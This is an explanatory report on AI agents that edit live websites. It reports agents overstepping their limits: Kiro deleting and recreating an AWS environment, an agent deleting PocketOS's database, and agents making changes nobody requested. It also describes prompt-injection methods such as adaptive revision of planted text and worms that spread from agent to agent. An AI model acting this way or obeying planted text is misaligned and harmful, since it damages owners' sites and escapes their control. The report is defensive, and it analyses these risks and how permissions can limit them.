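Published success rates for prompt injection range from below 1 percent to above 90 percent, largely because researchers test different kinds of attacker. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested two kinds on the same agents, one who uses a fixed text and one who revises it after each failure. The researchers ran seven models on 1,024 tasks in which an agent encounters planted text. They first tried each text as written. If it failed, they revised it and tried again until an automatic check confirmed that the attack had worked, up to a limit of 64 attempts in all.

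The original texts succeeded on 0.49 to 4 percent of tasks, and the revisions raised the rates to between 31 and 95 percent. The researchers also separated attacks meant only to change the agent's answer from those meant to change something in the application, such as a record or a setting. The table gives the success rates for four of the seven models.

| Model | Original text | After revision, all goals | After revision, changing the answer | After revision, changing the application |
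|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

The last column matters most for agents with write access. The rates there are lower for every model, and much lower for Sonnet 5. Even so, a patient attacker got Sonnet 5 to make an unwanted change in about one task in thirteen. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the four models with the original texts but more than twice Sonnet 5's rate after revision, so a test with fixed texts would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 as more resistant than Sonnet 5.

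An attack may take up to 64 attempts, and the owner of a bakery's blog might notice dozens of strange comments. An attacker can avoid this by practising elsewhere on an agent that uses the same model. Choosing a different model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers found a successful attack against all seven models on 284 of the tasks, about 28 percent.

The owner's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted requests by how much they left for the agent to decide. In one set of simulated banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the request left the action open, 23.2 percent for requests in between, and 13.9 percent when the request specified everything. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other sets of tasks generally showed the same order.

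A likely reason is that an extra step looks out of place when the owner has said exactly what to do. An agent told to "change the opening hours to 8 to 4" has no reason to edit a phone number, but one told to "go through the new comments and deal with whatever they raise" has a reason to do almost anything a comment asks. Unfortunately, open requests like the second one save owners the most time.

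### What defences change

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the agent's standing instructions not to obey text it finds on a page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested three such warnings against planted pop-ups, using an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, and found that they made practically no difference. Without an effective defence, the agent tried to follow the pop-up in 98.8 percent of runs and completed the attacker's task in 35.1 percent. With the warnings, it tried in at least 97.1 percent and completed the task in 35.1 to 38 percent.

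The agent tried to obey in nearly every attack but completed only 35 percent of them, so the rest failed mostly because it didn't manage to finish, not because it resisted. A more capable model that obeyed as readily would probably finish more often. Models also differ in how readily they obey, as the *BrowseSafe++* results show, so the figures for one small model don't carry over to the agents that most site owners use.

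Filters meant to remove planted text before the agent acts on it must be strict to catch attacks, but a strict filter also blocks harmless material. *AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every fixed attack, but attacks that the researchers adapted still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time. With no attack present, the filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. A site owner would probably switch off a filter that made the agent fail at more than a third of the work it used to do. *WARD*'s invented bike listings show why it is hard to do better. A filter strict enough to catch that box would also block many genuine ones.

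A third approach is to limit the damage when the model obeys an attacker's instructions, as it sometimes will. *Prismata* (2026) presents a system that removes or downgrades untrusted parts of a page. It cut the average success rate of attacks on web agents from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. Agents under attack still completed only 23 percent of their owners' tasks, up from 4.5 percent without the system, so an attacker who could no longer control the agent could often still stop it from doing its job. For a bakery, a failed update is much better than a malicious one, because the old page stays in place.

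*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, and one adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The researchers contrast this with other work on defences inside the model, where adapted attacks have raised success from nearly zero to over 90 percent. They acknowledge that their own test used only one hand-written attack on one weak model, so the low figure may be due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence.

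### Planted text that passes from agent to agent

Each of these tests ends when one agent obeys or refuses, but an agent with write access can also copy planted text into something that other agents read. Suppose the bakery's agent writes a page answering customers' questions from the comments. One comment contains planted text, including a request to repeat it in whatever the agent writes, and the agent copies it onto the page. Another agent, which updates entries in a local business directory, then reads the page and copies the text into the directory. This exposes every other agent that uses the directory to the planted text.

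Each owner in this example has approved an ordinary task, and none of the agents communicates directly with another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* studies this kind of spread, through reading and writing tasks that people have authorised. Earlier researchers mostly examined agents that send each other messages or process incoming email automatically. Spread through shared content is harder to block, because websites exist to publish material for others to read.

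Planted text spreads only if the models reading it follow its instructions, so how far it spreads depends on how likely each model is to comply. The Wikimedia worm did not have this limit, because every browser ran its code in the same way.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Morris-II, an experiment with email assistants that produced the best-known measurement. The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Each assistant automatically stored incoming mail and drew on it when writing new messages, so planted text in an old message could end up in a new one. In one configuration, about one in five messages the assistants generated compromised a new assistant.

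If each copy of the text reaches *n* new agents and each of them obeys with probability *p*, each compromised agent compromises *n* × *p* more on average. The text keeps spreading if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. At the Morris-II rate of one in five, it keeps spreading only if each compromised assistant sends messages to more than five new recipients. On a website, *n* is the number of other agents that read the page and can write somewhere themselves. A popular directory could easily have more than five such readers, but a small bakery's contact page probably doesn't.

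The calculation rests on two assumptions that are not quite true: that every agent is equally likely to obey, and that the text survives copying intact. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of self-spreading text among groups of agents, found that a text without clear instructions to pass it on tends to die out as agents stop repeating it. This helps defenders, because a text that spreads well has to contain a request to pass it on, which a warning can describe. In that study, a warning against self-spreading instructions gave the agents fairly general protection, and stronger Claude models tended to resist without one. The researchers acknowledge that a text might still get through if it persuaded a model to ignore its standing instructions.

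The warnings in the pop-up experiment failed, but in that experiment the attacker needed only one agent to obey. A warning against self-spreading text can stop the spread even if some agents still obey the text. If the warning lowers the chance of obeying from one in five to one in fifty, each copy must reach more than 50 new readers on average for the text to keep spreading. This would protect most small sites, but not a directory or a shared help page that hundreds of agents read.

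## How agents differ from human administrators

Human administrators also delete the wrong database, break shared footers and believe messages from strangers. If agents add a new risk, it must come from something they do differently. Speed alone would not be a new risk, because ordinary automation has spread mistakes quickly for years. In December 2021, for example, an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable caused a surge of traffic that cut users off from some of the company's cloud services. Fortune (2021) reported effects on Disney's parks, Netflix videos and robot vacuum cleaners.

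A conventional program repeats steps that its author wrote in advance. A human administrator can work out new steps, but usually takes long enough for a colleague to question them. An agent can work out new steps and carry them out at nearly a program's speed. For example, an agent deleted PocketOS's database without having been programmed to do so, and it finished before anyone had time to object.

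### Wrong edits before anyone notices

A simple formula shows why speed matters:

wrong edits before discovery = edits per hour × hours until someone notices × error rate

Suppose, for illustration, that an administrator makes 12 edits an hour and an agent makes 600, that one in a hundred of each one's edits is wrong, and that nobody notices the errors for two hours. In that time, the administrator makes an average of 12 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.24 wrong edits, and the agent makes 600 × 2 × 0.01 = 12.

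| | Edits per hour | Time until noticed | Error rate | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 12 | 2 hours | 1% | 0.24 |
| Agent | 600 | 2 hours | 1% | 12 |
| Agent with faster detection | 600 | 2.4 minutes | 1% | 0.24 |
| More accurate agent | 600 | 2 hours | 0.02% | 0.24 |

The agent would do more damage than the administrator unless it made only one mistake in 5,000 edits or somebody noticed its mistakes within two and a half minutes.

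The comparison slightly favors the administrator, because the agent also does 50 times as much work in those two hours. If the job is to rewrite 1,200 product descriptions, each makes 12 mistakes on average by the end. But the administrator makes her first mistake after about 100 descriptions, which take her a little over eight hours. When somebody notices two hours later, she can avoid repeating it in the nearly 1,080 descriptions she has left. The agent makes its first mistake after about ten minutes and finishes the job before anyone notices.

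Few organisations have fifty times as many useful edits to make, so real increases in volume are much smaller. Still, if nothing else changes, doubling the number of edits doubles the number of wrong ones. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its testing and its capacity to roll changes back after its monthly count of merged changes more than doubled.

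### The same mistake on 200 sites

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show another difference between agents and human administrators. Suppose 200 administrators each update one site, and each has a 1 percent chance of breaking it, whatever the others do. On average, they break 200 × 0.01 = 2 sites. They break none about 13 percent of the time and more than five less than 2 percent of the time. The chance that they break all 200 is 0.01²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

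Now suppose that one agent gives all 200 sites the same instruction, with a 1 percent chance that an error in it breaks every site. The average number of broken sites is still two, but 99 times out of 100 no site breaks, and the other time all 200 do.

Statisticians call errors that tend to occur together correlated. Most real cases fall between these two extremes, since an instruction that breaks one site may work on another with a different theme. If *n* is the number of sites, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between errors on any two sites, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is:

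√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

For 200 sites and a 1 percent error rate, this gives:

| Correlation between sites | Average sites broken | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent administrators) | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 1 (one instruction that works everywhere or nowhere) | 2 | 19.9 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between site failures makes the number of broken sites more than four times as variable. This matters because an agency can only make so many repairs at a time. Two employees can probably fix two broken sites in a morning, but they can't answer 200 clients at once.

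Correlated errors have the advantage that two hundred broken sites attract attention sooner than two, and a single correction may repair them all. Human errors can also be correlated, for example when everyone at an agency follows the same outdated instructions.

The administrators of 200 unrelated businesses have different training and habits, so their mistakes are probably close to independent. If those businesses all use agents built on one model, the same misleading page or ambiguous setting could cause the same mistake at many of them. An attacker who planted text that manipulated one of these agents could also reuse it against the others.

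### Whether different models make different mistakes

The available research suggests that using a variety of models only partly solves this problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

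In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with more answer options, the agreement was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Writing programs is a little closer to editing a website than answering multiple-choice questions is. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then recorded which of the remaining tests each program failed. On average, about 66 percent of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On tests with unusual inputs,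 such as the largest number allowed, the figure was 72 percent.

The researchers then combined five programs at a time and took the majority result. This raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is only 44 percent of the improvement they would expect from independent programs. When all five programs came from the same model, that figure fell to 24 percent. A site owner who wants a second opinion should therefore get it from a different model, without expecting it to be independent.

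Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. The two results may be compatible, because a multiple-choice question that most good models get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, while a program can go wrong in many ways. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) offers some support for Nogueira and colleagues' more hopeful result. Seven models attempted 100 changes that experienced engineers had requested in codebases the engineers knew, and the top two scored practically the same but differed in which tasks they did well.

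The best comparison with people comes from a repeated experiment. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents from five systems. The agents produced 69 programs, and the researchers ran the 48 that passed an entry test on a million random cases each.

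Two or more of the programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but several instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The agents made this mistake in three programming languages. A few kinds of error, mostly in geometric calculations, also caused most of the shared failures in 1986.

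Both people and agents tend to go wrong where a task is difficult or its instructions are unclear, so correlated error is not unique to language models. Combining programs still helped on average. When Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases.

Voting doesn't always improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. None of these experiments measured mistakes on live websites, so they can't be used to estimate *ρ* for the 200 sites, but they do make it unsafe to assume that *ρ* is zero.

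### Local knowledge

An employee who has worked at an agency for a year probably knows which clients share a theme, which plugin breaks when updated, and which page of the internal handbook is out of date. An agent can draw only on its model's training and what it can read during the task, and much of the local knowledge that protects a site isn't written down.

*CrossSWE* (2026) shows one result of this kind of gap. It tested agents on changes that involved several linked repositories, where developers store the separate parts of a larger system. The agents failed most often because the parts were inconsistent, for example when one sent data in a form that another couldn't accept. This caused 44 percent of the tested GPT model's failures and 41 percent of the Claude model's. A website's theme, plugins and outside services, such as payment systems, are linked in a similar way.

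Agents also have trouble anticipating problems that nobody mentions. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 212 real coding tasks where the original code change had a defect that a later change fixed. An agent succeeded only if it completed the original task and avoided that defect. The models' success rates ranged from 6 to 25 percent. These rates show that agents can't be relied on to foresee such defects, but the projects' own developers had presumably missed them the first time too, so the study doesn't show that people do better.

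An agent may copy a team's visible habits even when they are bad. Viktor Farcic, co-host of the podcast DevOps Paradox, argues in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) that an agent reads how a team already works and produces more of the same. A team with unreliable tests will get more of them. A new employee might do the same for a few weeks, but would be more likely to ask whether the tests are supposed to fail.

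### Readiness to stop and ask

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In about 10 percent of the episodes in which the two were at odds, the agent had gone beyond the developer's request. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. Others took a small task as a reason to add new infrastructure. The equivalent on a live site would be an agent that removes a plugin when the owner has only asked why the checkout page is slow.

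The study covers only agents, so it can't show that people overstep less often. Still, most employees understand that a question about the checkout page isn't an instruction to rebuild it, and those who are unsure can ask a colleague before changing anything.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measured similar behaviour in controlled tests. Agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of file-management tasks. In up to 53 percent of system tasks, they made changes to the working environment that nobody had requested, such as installing extra software. The same model behaved very differently in different agent programs, so whether an agent asks first depends partly on how the program is designed. A developer can make an agent request approval before every change, though people who receive too many requests may stop reading them.

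### Patience with checks

Agents have a clear advantage over people in repetitive checking. After changing a shared footer, a person might look at one or two pages and move on. An agent can open all 50 pages, test every link and do the same after the next edit. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. In one run, an agent on Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the fault, made a single edit and tested the result several times before submitting it.

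Checking is less useful when the agent has to judge for itself whether something is right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects, each building on the work before it. The agents could complete most of the requests individually but only about half of the chains. When an agent missed a mistake, it built the rest of the chain on it. When asked to review work, the agents could barely tell correct work from incorrect work.

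In the same experiment, however, code that an agent had written and that had passed verification was nearly as good a basis for further work as verified code written by a person. An agent's patience is therefore most useful for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a link works or a price matches the supplier's list, and much less useful for deciding whether a page gives customers the right impression.

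### Answering for a mistake

An employee who breaks a client's site has to explain it to a manager, may lose her job and will probably be more careful next time. An agent has no job to lose, and it may start its next task with no memory of the mistake unless somebody has saved a note about it. Its explanation of what it did may also be wrong.

A system can record every call an agent makes. An employee who is afraid of getting into trouble might delay reporting a mistake or leave out part of the story, but an agent doesn't have that fear.

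In practice, a person or company has to answer for an agent's changes, but the person may not have known what the agent was about to do. This was the central issue in a dispute about Amazon's own tools.

### The Kiro disruption in December 2025

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was down for 13 hours.

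The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It argued that the misconfigured role, or set of permissions, could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. Afterwards, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

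The two accounts conflict less than they seemed to in the public argument. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". That explains how the agent could delete an environment but not why it chose to, which Amazon's published reply doesn't address. As at PocketOS, the damage required both a bad decision and a permission that let the agent act on it.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But comparing agents with human administrators requires knowing how often a person would have done so, which can't be determined from a single incident. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders can't check this without figures for how many changes people and agents made.

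The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that both outages were "small but entirely foreseeable." Amazon publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute seems to be about which part of the company it affected, not whether it happened.

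In the Kiro case, an agent with too many permissions disrupted a minor but live service at Amazon, one of the world's most experienced cloud companies. The accounts of the agent's reasoning and the 13-hour duration come from anonymous sources. Amazon called the event brief but did not say in its reply how long it lasted.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

The next dispute concerned Amazon's retail website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to a Financial Times report recounted in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During the worst of them, on 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information for about six hours.

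Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeats figures for two of the outages from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On 2 March, wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents listed an AI tool, which NDTV identifies as Amazon's coding assistant Q, among the contributors. The outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, more than 50 times as many. The documents attributed that outage to a change that one operator could make without guardrails to stop it, and did not name AI as a cause.

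The Financial Times and CNBC saw another document, prepared for a 10 March meeting about the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents that had begun in the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail systems, also wrote that Amazon hadn't fully established best practices and safeguards for using generative AI.

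Amazon denied that AI had caused the outages. It said that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code and that AWS was not involved. According to Amazon, the engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and the error had a wider effect than Amazon's systems should have allowed.

Amazon's denial that AI-written code was involved is consistent with the documents, since AI can contribute to a change without writing the code. Its claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because by its own account the engineer made the mistake after following an AI tool's bad advice. An experienced colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date, but an engineer could also have made the same mistake by reading the old page without an AI tool.

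The deleted reference is weaker evidence than it may seem. It shows that someone preparing the meeting believed AI-assisted changes had contributed to several incidents. The deletion could mean that Amazon wanted to hide the connection or that somebody checked the claim and found it wrong.

None of the published accounts shows an agent changing the retail site by itself. The outages show only that a company can lose millions of orders from one mistaken, far-reaching change. The largest loss came from a person's change, so a control that applied only to agents would not have prevented it.

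Amazon responded more broadly, with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. They also had to follow automated reliability checks. Treadwell called the general aim "controlled friction".

Rogelberg (2026) notes in *'Proceed with caution'* that Amazon denied a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The denial can be true even though the reset added reviews, because those reviews apply to every important change, whether or not AI was used.

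### Change failures as AI use has grown

Researchers and software companies have looked beyond single incidents to study whether changes fail more often as developers use more AI. In most of this development, people still review and release what the AI writes, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent that edits a live site by itself.

The longest-running evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. Its measures include the change failure rate, which RedMonk (2025) describes as the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and made because of a problem on the live system.

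In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2 percent fall in stability, according to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026). A year later, teams that used more AI were delivering more, but their releases were still less stable. Google Cloud (2025) says this is because faster development exposes weaknesses in later stages, such as testing. DORA's leader, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he had expected speed to improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster.

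These are associations in survey answers, so they don't prove that AI caused the instability. Teams under pressure to release quickly may both use more AI and test less.

A 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI uses a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5 to 6 percent after a company adopts AI, according to 7ynk3r's blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026). The number of failures also depends on how many changes the company makes. For example, if a company makes 1,000 changes a month with a 5 percent failure rate, 50 fail. If it doubles its output, as Spotify did, and the failure rate rises to 6 percent, 120 fail. Of the 70 extra failures, 50 come from the higher volume and 20 from the higher rate.

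Software vendors have published more dramatic figures. Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers and found that incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) had risen by 242.7 percent. 7ynk3r gives almost the same figure and a rise of nearly 60 percent in monthly incidents. But Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2 percent more pull requests. With that increase, 60 percent more incidents would mean only about 38 percent more per pull request. The figures probably come from different groups of teams or different ways of averaging, so the 242.7 percent rise is a poor guide to what a typical team should expect.

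Harness (2026), which sells software for releasing code, surveyed 700 engineers and managers. Teams that used AI coding tools several times a day reported taking an average of 7.6 hours to resolve a problem on a live system, compared with 6.3 hours for weekly users. Respondents estimated these times, and heavier users may work on more complicated systems. Another vendor, Opsera (2026), claims that with AI, code passes a larger share of tests and fewer bugs get through, but the code has 15 to 18 percent more security vulnerabilities per line.

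CircleCI (2026) has the largest set of direct measurements, covering nearly 28 million automated runs from September 2025 on its service for testing and releasing software. The average number of runs per day rose 59 percent in a year, although the median team's rose only 4 percent. On the main branch, the shared copy of the code from which teams normally release, 70.8 percent of runs succeeded. Thoughtworks, a consulting firm that sponsored the report, calls this the lowest rate in five years. A failed run often stops a faulty change before customers see it, so some of the decline may come from tests catching a larger number of bad changes.

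## Deciding what an agent may change

An owner can use permissions to limit what an agent's mistakes will damage, even without knowing which mistakes it will make. The PocketOS agent could delete the live database only because the token it found allowed deletions, and Kiro could delete an AWS environment only because its role did. Permissions apply whether an agent has misunderstood its task or is obeying a stranger's comment, so they still help when a defence against prompt injection fails.

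### How WordPress checks a request

When the bakery's agent sends a request to change the opening hours, WordPress uses the token to find the account behind it. The account has a role, such as Editor, which is a list of permissions that WordPress calls capabilities. WordPress determines which capability the operation and object require, here an edit to the contact page, and refuses the request if the role doesn't include it.

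The same operation can require different capabilities depending on the object being changed. The *WordPress 7.1 Field Guide* (Make WordPress, 2026) gives the example of the Author role, which usually lets people edit their own posts but not anyone else's. WordPress would therefore let an agent using an Author's account correct that author's posts, but not a colleague's.

Many role-based permission systems limit the kind of change an account can make but not how many pages the change affects. WordPress reserves templates and global styles for Administrators by default, but it stores synced patterns much like posts, so Editors can change them. If the bakery's phone number is in a synced pattern on 40 pages, an agent with the Editor role can change all 40 with the same permission it needs to fix a typo on one.

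The Author role has a less obvious gap. An Author can't edit her colleagues' pages, but she can edit a synced pattern she created, and the new version appears on every page where a colleague has used it. The number of pages she can change this way can also grow after the owner has set the permissions. A pattern that appears on two pages in January may appear on 40 by June, although her role is the same.

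The Administrator role is too broad for small jobs. An agent needs it to correct one word in the footer, but the role also lets it switch the theme or delete other people's accounts.

### What the Abilities API enforces

An agent that works through the Abilities API is subject to further checks, but WordPress enforces only some of the API's five apparent limits on agents.

| Part of the API | What it covers | What WordPress does with it |
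|---|---|---|
| Input schema | The form of a request | Refuses requests that don't fit |
| Permission callback | Whether this account may run the ability | Refuses the call if the developer's code does |
| Annotations (read-only, destructive, idempotent) | The effects to expect | Passes them on as information |
| `public` flag | Whether outside programs can find the ability | Controls visibility, not permission |
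| `show_in_abilities` flag | Which settings and types of content WordPress's own abilities can use | Limits those abilities, but not other routes to the same data |

The input schema lists the inputs an ability accepts, with their types and sometimes their permitted values. According to Make WordPress' *Abilities API improvements in WordPress 7.1* (2026), an agent that asks for an unknown field gets an error before the ability's own code runs. This catches malformed requests, but a well-formed request with the wrong value still passes. If the agent sends "4 to 8" when it should have sent "8 to 4", WordPress accepts it because both are valid text.

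WordPress next runs the permission callback, a function written by the ability's developer that usually checks whether the account has a certain capability. The action itself comes after this check. According to Make WordPress, every ability has had to include a permission callback since version 0.2.0 of the API, which was released before the API became part of WordPress. However, a function that approves everybody also meets the requirement, so an owner who installs a plugin with abilities relies on its developer to have written a sensible check.

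Experienced developers can get this wrong too. WordPress 7.2 was going to include a Secrets API for plugins to store passwords and tokens. The API defined capabilities for managing secrets, but the contributor Peter Wilson found that the code never checked them when someone set a secret, according to Search Engine Journal's *WordPress 7.2 Arrives Dec. 8*. WordPress removed the feature on 17 November, partly for other reasons, before it reached a finished release.

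The annotations are labels that a developer attaches to an ability to describe how it behaves. A read-only ability should change nothing, a destructive one may delete or overwrite something, and an idempotent one has no further effect if an agent repeats the same call. An agent's software can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation or whether it can safely retry after an error. But an ability labelled read-only can still change the database if its code writes to it and the account has permission.

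A label can be defensible and still mislead an agent about which changes need confirmation. In *Add WordPress `core/settings-get` ability*, a ticket on WordPress's bug tracker, jorgefilipecosta proposed a companion ability that changes settings and labelled it as not destructive. Renaming a site overwrites the old name, and WordPress keeps no revision history for settings as it does for posts. The label is defensible because renaming removes nothing from the site, but an agent that asked for confirmation only before calls labelled destructive would rename the site without asking.

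The `public` flag determines whether outside programs, such as agents, can discover a WordPress ability. Make WordPress's *A unified public exposure flag for Abilities in WordPress 7.1* (2026) warns developers not to treat the flag as a security boundary. WP-CLI, for instance, ignores it and lists every ability.

The `show_in_abilities` flag controls which data WordPress's own abilities may use. A developer adds it to a setting or a type of content, and abilities can't use anything without it. The WordPress developers who proposed the flag gave the example of a secret that the administration screens need but an agent should never see. The flag protects such a secret as long as abilities are the agent's only way into the site. An agent that also has a password for the REST API, WordPress's general programming interface, may be able to read the secret there.

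None of these parts measures reach, but version 7.1 lets developers add a limit by having a plugin attach its own test to an ability's input. In Make WordPress's example, the test blocks messages to any address outside one company's domain. An agency could use the same method to block edits to a synced pattern that appears on more than ten pages, though its developers would have to write the code that counts the pages.

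Version 7.1 also lets a plugin log each call before any check runs, so the log includes calls that WordPress refuses. An agent that suddenly makes several forbidden requests may have read planted text, and an owner who sees those requests can investigate before one succeeds.

### What WordPress itself had released by December 2026

In July 2026, WordPress developers proposed that version 7.1 include three new abilities for reading a site's settings, content and users. According to Make WordPress' *Merge Proposal*, several projects had already built their own ability to fetch a post, and a shared version would give the community one place to review its permissions. The developers left the abilities to manage settings, content and users for version 7.2 or later. Abilities for comments, media, themes and plugins would follow, with "extra guardrails for higher-risk operations", which the developers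 did not describe.

Under the plan, the future ability to manage content might accept an action such as "publish" or "move to trash", whereas an agent now has to know which database field to change. Permissions could then be more precise, for example by allowing an agent to edit drafts but not publish them.

The proposal leaves prompt injection out of its scope. The abilities return stored text unchanged, so the agent must treat it as information, not instructions. Language models can't do this reliably, so an agent that reads planted text through a read-only ability may follow it and make changes through another tool that has write access.

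Even the abilities for reading data took longer than planned. WordPress added one for settings early in the year but withdrew it on 19 February. jorgefilipecosta (2026), in *Changeset 61690*, explained that the others had missed the deadline for version 7.0 and that one ability alone added little. After feedback on the July proposal, the developers moved the settings ability from 7.1 to 7.2. Version 7.1 improved the API's checks but added no new abilities.

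At the start of December, the latest stable version of WordPress was 7.1.5, and 7.2 was due on 8 December. TecAdmin's *WordPress 7.2* (2026) describes a test of the fourth release candidate, a nearly final version that could receive only bug fixes. This candidate contained six abilities: three existing ones and three new ones for querying content, users and settings. Search Engine Journal confirms that the new ones are read-only. The content ability also requires a logged-in user and checks that this user may read each post it returns.

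WordPress itself therefore still had no ability that writes. In September, Make WordPress' *Abilities API component* listed tickets for managing content and updating settings as planned for 7.2, but neither appears in the release candidate. Dubey (2026), in *WordPress 7.3 Agentic Web Plan*, reports a 28 October plan to add MCP and OAuth to version 7.3 and do further work on abilities. OAuth is a standard that lets an owner approve a program's access in her browser without giving it her password.

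This caution is sensible for software that so many sites run, but owners who want to let agents write to their sites can already do so through plugins and hosting companies. Each of these has its own permission checks. Until WordPress has its own abilities for writing to sites, those checks will get less shared scrutiny than the checks in WordPress's own code.

### Using the owner's account or a separate one

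The simplest arrangement is for an agent to use the account of the person who connects it. *Agent Abilities for MCP* does this when an owner approves the connection through OAuth. The owner doesn't have to set up a new account, and an employee's agent can't do anything the employee couldn't do.

An agent that acts through a person's account usually has more permissions than its task needs. The bakery's owner is an Administrator, so WordPress lets her agent do almost anything, and only the plugin's list of abilities limits it. WordPress also records the agent's edits under her name, which makes it harder to find out later whether she or the agent changed the phone number.

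A separate account lets the owner tell the agent's changes from her own. *Agent Abilities for MCP* can create a user with few permissions for the agent, and the owner can disable that user without locking herself out. But WordPress's standard roles are a poor fit for many small tasks. An Author can't edit pages, so an agent that keeps the opening hours up to date needs to be an Editor, and an Editor can rewrite or delete every page on the site. The owner could define a narrower role, but she would need some code or another plugin.

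The type of credential also affects how much of the site an agent can reach. For a separate account, the plugin's instructions suggest an Application Password, which WordPress issues for use by a program. *Agent Abilities for MCP* warns that this password works across the whole site, limited only by the user's role, whereas its OAuth tokens work only at the plugin's own connection point.

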